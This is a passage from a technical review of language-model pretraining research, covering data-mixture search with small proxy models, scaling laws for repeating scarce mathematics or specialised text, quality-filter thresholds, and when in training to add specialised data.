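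The results also call for caution because the search used practice questions from the same benchmarks that later measured success, so it might have favoured text that resembles them. The gains on HumanEval and MATH, which the search never used, make this less worrying, although both tests are similar to the target benchmarks. The LinMix team also chose the settings for the competing methods. Its criterion was sensible, but in its experiments with only 24 web domains, where the Dirichlet method works well, LinMix was ahead by just one to three per cent on accuracy.

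The search also took a lot of compute. The 512 proxies took about 1,300 GPU-hours, at 2.6 each, compared with 1,700 for one of the large models. The team had used 30-million-parameter proxies for its 24 web topics, with a twelfth of the compute, but moved to 100 million parameters because code and mathematics are harder. The same proxies can serve any number of targets, and the search would take less compute relative to the final run if that run were longer.

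LinMix's scores in that table come from three different models, one for each target. Nobody reports how the model built for HellaSwag did on GSM8K, but its mixture had less mathematics, which could have lowered that score a lot. A developer who wants all three skills must decide how many points on one benchmark to give up for a point on another, because a regression can't determine that trade-off.

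### How often small runs pick the better corpus

*DataDecide* (2025) tested whether small runs can be used to choose between whole corpora. The team trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 corpora, with up to 100 billion tokens. They then compared the corpora in pairs, counting a prediction as correct if the corpus that did better in the small runs also produced the better billion-parameter model.

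Ranking the corpora with 150-million-parameter models gave the right decision for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The 25 corpora make 300 pairs, so roughly 60 decisions were wrong, though choosing the worse of two nearly equal corpora does very little harm. The team also tried eight methods that fit scaling laws to several small sizes, but none gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the corpora at one size.

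Small models that solve no programming problems can still show which corpus teaches code better if they are scored with a continuous measure, whereas accuracy can't rank them. Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI), which built the suite, found that predictions based on accuracy could be no better than chance on MBPP and HumanEval. With continuous measures based on the probability of the correct answer, *DataDecide* reports that both tests became more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the compute of the largest runs. For a run with a billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, 0.01% is about $6 \times 10^{16}$ FLOPs. Krajewski and colleagues used models of about that scale to estimate chance-level performance.

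*DataDecide* lists two code benchmarks, but no mathematics benchmarks, as more than 80% predictable. The LinMix results partly make up for the missing mathematics evidence. These are its four models for GSM8K, with the bits per byte on correct answers and the share of problems solved.

| Mixture | Bits per byte | GSM8K solved |
|---|---|---|
| RegMix | 0.418 | 13.5% |
| Natural proportions | 0.403 | 21.4% |
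| Olmix | 0.391 | 29.4% |
| LinMix | 0.383 | 33.7% |

The two measures rank the mixtures in the same order, and they do so on MATH too. The model trained on LinMix has 5% lower bits per byte than the one trained on the natural proportions, and it solves 57% more problems. Hamidieh and colleagues found a weaker link across unrelated public models. Bits per byte therefore seems a good guide to mathematics performance when only the mixture changes, though this evidence comes from just four models.

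Even with a continuous measure, a search can be unreliable if its proxies all train on similar proportions. This is why RegMix chose a bad mixture for GSM8K, although it also used the bits per byte of 512 proxies. In cross-validation, where a regression has to rank proxies it hasn't seen, LinMix's sampling gave rank correlations of at least 0.94 for all three skills, while the Dirichlet method reached at most 0.68.

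### When good mathematics runs out

Proxies usually train too briefly to repeat any data, which can make a large share of scarce data look better than it is. The OLMo 3 team collected 34 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and trained on about six trillion tokens in total. A proxy that trains on 3.2 billion tokens with 20% mathematics needs only 0.64 billion tokens of it. The same share in the full run would need 1.2 trillion, or about 35 passes through the 34 billion. LinMix avoids this problem by limiting each domain so that nothing repeats, while Olmix allows up to four passes.

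The limit of four passes comes from experiments in which models were trained repeatedly on their whole corpus. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied the more realistic case in which only one source is repeated and the rest of the data is new. They trained more than 2,000 models in which the scarce source was mathematics, another language, academic papers or high-quality web text. The best number of passes over that source grew with the length of training and often reached 15 to 20. In one set of runs with very little Wikipedia and academic text, it was about 30.

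If the run has $D_{\text{total}}$ tokens and gives a share *h* to a source with $D_{\text{target}}$ unique tokens, the number of passes is

$$r = \frac{h\,D_{\text{total}}}{D_{\text{target}}}$$

The law converts these passes into an equivalent amount of fresh text from the same source:

$$D_T = D_{\text{target}}\Big(1 + r_1\big(1 - e^{-(r-1)/r_1}\big)\Big)$$

While *r* is small, each pass counts almost in full. As *r* grows, $D_T$ levels off at $(1 + r_1)$ times the unique text. Adding the general text gives the run's effective data:

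$$D_{\text{eff}} = \tau D_T + (1-h)\,D_{\text{total}}$$

Here τ is the value of a token from the scarce source relative to a token of general text. General text never repeats, so its contribution doesn't level off. The predicted loss on the scarce domain is

$$L = E + \gamma h + A\,D_{\text{eff}}^{-\alpha}$$

where γ*h* is a small penalty for a high share and the last part is the data term.

This example uses invented constants. The training run is a trillion tokens long, and there are ten billion tokens of good mathematics. With tokens counted in billions, the constants are $r_1$ = 10, τ = 20, *E* = 1.5, *A* = 8, α = 0.3 and γ = 0.2.

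| Share of mathematics | Passes | Worth in fresh tokens | Predicted loss on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 billion | 2.458 |
| 4% | 4 | 36 billion | 2.370 |
| 10% | 10 | 69 billion | 2.306 |
| 20% | 20 | 95 billion | 2.288 |
| 40% | 40 | 108 billion | 2.323 |

Going from 10 to 20 passes uses another 100 billion training tokens and lowers the loss by only 0.018. Going from 20 to 40 raises the loss, because the extra passes lower the data term by only about 0.005 while the penalty for the higher share rises by 0.04. If the developer instead found another ten billion tokens of equally good mathematics and kept the share at 20%, the loss would fall to 2.227. That drop is more than three times the one from doubling the share from 10% to 20%.

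The mathematics experiments used OpenWebMath, cut down to between 10 million and a billion tokens, with DCLM as the general text. The models had between 101 million and 805 million parameters. When Sedova and colleagues fitted the law to the first half of each run and predicted the second, the share calculated from it was typically off by a factor of about 1.35. A version of the law that treats repeated tokens as new was off by a factor of ten. On a model larger than any in the fit, using the share from the new law wasted 24% of the training tokens, compared with 97% for the version that treats repeated tokens as new. An older formula, in which the value of data decays with each pass, did slightly better than the new law, at 22%.

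These figures all measure loss. The team benchmarked its German models, whose scores rose with the amount of unique German text, but didn't test whether its mathematics models could solve problems. The models are also small. Larger models in the experiments memorised repeated text sooner, especially in mathematics, although they still reached a lower loss than small models before overfitting. The best number of passes fell as models grew, so 15 to 20 may be too many for a model with tens of billions of parameters. OLMo 3's four or five passes through its mathematical pages seem cautious by comparison.

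The law also can't describe overfitting during a run. For any fixed share, $D_{\text{eff}}$ grows with every training token, so the predicted loss always falls, whereas the real loss in many of the runs turned upwards. A law from Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026), in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, allows for this by adding two curves:

$$L_{\text{test}} = \big(A\,T^{-b} + C\big) + G\,T^{\,g}$$

Here *T* is the number of training tokens so far. The part in brackets is the loss on the training copies of the scarce text, which keeps falling. The last term is the gap between training and test loss, which keeps growing as the model memorises. The constants depend on the share. Baek's team fitted the law to a 300-million-token collection of written music at shares of up to 5%, and predicted that a model trained with a 10% share would start to overfit at around 70 billion training tokens. Overfitting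 began at about that point, after some 23 passes through the collection.

The best share therefore falls as training gets longer. In the music experiments, 10% was best for runs under 30 billion tokens, 5% from there to about 240 billion, and 2% beyond that. Anyone comparing shares directly in short pilot runs would have chosen 10%.

The two teams disagree on whether the share affects when overfitting begins. Sedova and colleagues report that it begins after a certain number of passes, whatever the share. But in Baek's experiments, overfitting had already begun after 23 passes with a 10% share, while a 5% share was still among the best after 33. Repeated text may do less harm when more fresh text separates the copies, but this is only a guess, because the teams used different data, models and learning-rate schedules.

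#### Loosening the filter

A developer who runs short of good data can also accept slightly worse data. Sedova and colleagues tested this with DCLM's quality classifier. The top 1% of pages contained 26 million tokens. For the first five billion tokens of training, pages between the 95th and 99th percentiles worked best. After that, a wider band that reached down to the 90th percentile worked best. By 30 billion tokens, the wider band had a loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for the top 1%, which the models had seen too often. When the team cut every band to the same size, the strictest filter always worked best. When they made every band ten times as large, which kept repetition low at sensible shares, the band from the 95th to the 99th percentile worked best for the whole run.

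The best quality threshold for a mathematics corpus probably depends on the length of the run in the same way. FineMath4+ (ten billion tokens) would suit a short final stage of training. A run of several trillion tokens with a few per cent of mathematics would repeat it dozens of times, and might do better with FineMath3+ (34 billion tokens). This is an extrapolation from quality scores on ordinary web pages, and nobody seems to have compared the two corpora in this way.

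When both code and mathematics are scarce, a developer may not need to test every combination of shares. Sedova and colleagues found the best number of passes separately for Wikipedia and academic papers (35 and 17), then used both numbers in one run. That run beat the best result from a search that kept the two shares in proportion to the sources' sizes.

### Adding a skill late in training

Many developers start from a finished model or discover a weakness after they have used most of their compute. TinyLlama's gains in mathematics and Granite-4 Micro's gains in mathematics and code suggest that developers can often still add a missing skill at that stage. But those experiments didn't include an otherwise identical model that received the same data from the start, so they don't show whether late data helps as much as early data.

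*The Finetuner's Fallacy* comes closer, though it is by DatologyAI, which sells data curation and has an interest in the answer. The team trained billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens of Dolma, a general corpus. For some of the models, they also mixed in 300 million tokens of specialised text throughout training, as 0.1% to 5% of the training tokens. They then fine-tuned all the models on the specialised text alone until the test loss stopped improving. The comparison is fair in that respect, because the models without early exposure could make as many passes over the specialised text as were useful to them.

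| Specialised text | Reduction in final loss from early exposure | Pretraining tokens needed without it, for the same loss | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofPile (mathematical proofs) | 1.5% | 1.56 times as many | 133% |
| MusicPile (written music) | 2.0% | 1.75 times as many | 81% |
| ChemPile (chemistry) | 0.8% | 1.40 times as many | 23% |

The last column is the basis for the paper's most quoted result, that a one-billion-parameter model trained on specialised data before fine-tuning beats a model three times its size that had none until fine-tuning. This was true only for mathematical proofs. The smaller model came close on music and fell far short on chemistry. Early specialised data would have improved the larger model too, and in the music experiments the benefit grew with model size.

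Even a 1.5% reduction in loss takes a lot of extra training near the end of a long run. On MATH, the gain was up to six percentage points, but the team used a four-option multiple-choice version of the test, so the figure doesn't show that the models got better at writing out solutions.

Baek and colleagues explain the differences between the three domains by their distance from ordinary web text, but the evidence for this is mixed. They describe ProofPile in one place as the furthest from the web, yet music gained more, and the statistical measures of distance they tried ranked the domains in different orders. A separate translation experiment is more convincing because it varied only the amount of ordinary Japanese in the pretraining data. Adding English–Japanese sentence pairs early produced a gain of about 2% when a tenth of the monolingual text was Japanese and about 5% when a thousandth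 was. If code works in the same way, early exposure should matter more for a corpus like C4 than for Dolma, which already includes source code and academic papers.

It is less clear why early exposure helps. The team's explanation is that fine-tuning on a small dataset quickly leads to memorisation. In all three domains, the test loss began to rise after about five passes. Models already trained on the text started fine-tuning with a lower loss and needed to change less, so they lost less of their general knowledge. Mixing general text back in during fine-tuning, a common precaution called replay, slowed the overfitting but didn't close the gap.

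#### Early in pretraining or just before the end

The abstract advises developers to use specialised data "as early in training as possible", but the main experiments don't test this. They compare using the data throughout pretraining with using it only in fine-tuning, and don't cover introducing it halfway through pretraining or in the last tenth.

The paper's one experiment on that question had the opposite result. The team cut the music data to 30 million tokens and trained one group of models on it throughout. Another model trained first on 180 billion tokens of general text, then on 20 billion tokens with 1% music. After fine-tuning, this model was better than any in the first group.

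| When the model met the music | Share | Tokens at that share | Passes before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout pretraining | 0.1% | 200 billion | about 7 |
| In the last tenth | 1% | 20 billion | about 7 |
| In fine-tuning only | none | none | 0 |

Baek and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because repeating a small dataset from the start means too many passes. That can't be the whole explanation, because the late schedule did better than a 0.1% share from the start, which the table shows involves the same seven passes. A model may retain more from recent training data, or it may learn more from specialised text once it models general text well. The late schedule also overfitted when it repeated just three million tokens of music 67 times.

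This fits what developers already do. SmolLM3's share of code rises from stage to stage, and OLMo 3 finished with a stage rich in mathematics and coding problems. Both teams use such data throughout training and more heavily at the end, a schedule that the DatologyAI experiments don't include.

There is little evidence from other groups. Baek and colleagues cite *Front-Loading Reasoning*, the 2025 experiments with trillion-token runs, for the finding that worked reasoning helps more in pretraining than in fine-tuning alone. Those experiments don't establish when during pretraining developers should add the data.

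Testing when to add code to C4 would take fairly little compute. The largest of the C4 models that Krajewski and colleagues trained used about 137 billion tokens. Three new models of the same size could each train on 117 billion tokens of C4 and 20 billion of code, without repeating any. The first would get 15% code throughout, the second would get all its code in the last fifth of the run, at a share of 73%, and the third would train on all its C4 first and then only on code. Loss on Python code and scores on HumanEval would show how much a late start hurts coding performance, and loss on C4 text would show how much forgetting occurs.

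Cost may decide the matter for many developers, whatever such a test finds. Putting specialised data into pretraining means paying for a pretraining run, whereas fine-tuning someone else's model costs very little. Baek and colleagues calculate that their billion-parameter model becomes cheaper overall than a fine-tuned three-billion-parameter model after processing about a trillion tokens in use. The calculation assumes that the two models are equally good, which was true or nearly true in two of the three domains they tested, proofs and music. For a developer who expects to process fewer tokens, fine-tuning a finished model is cheaper, even if that model learns the new skill less well.
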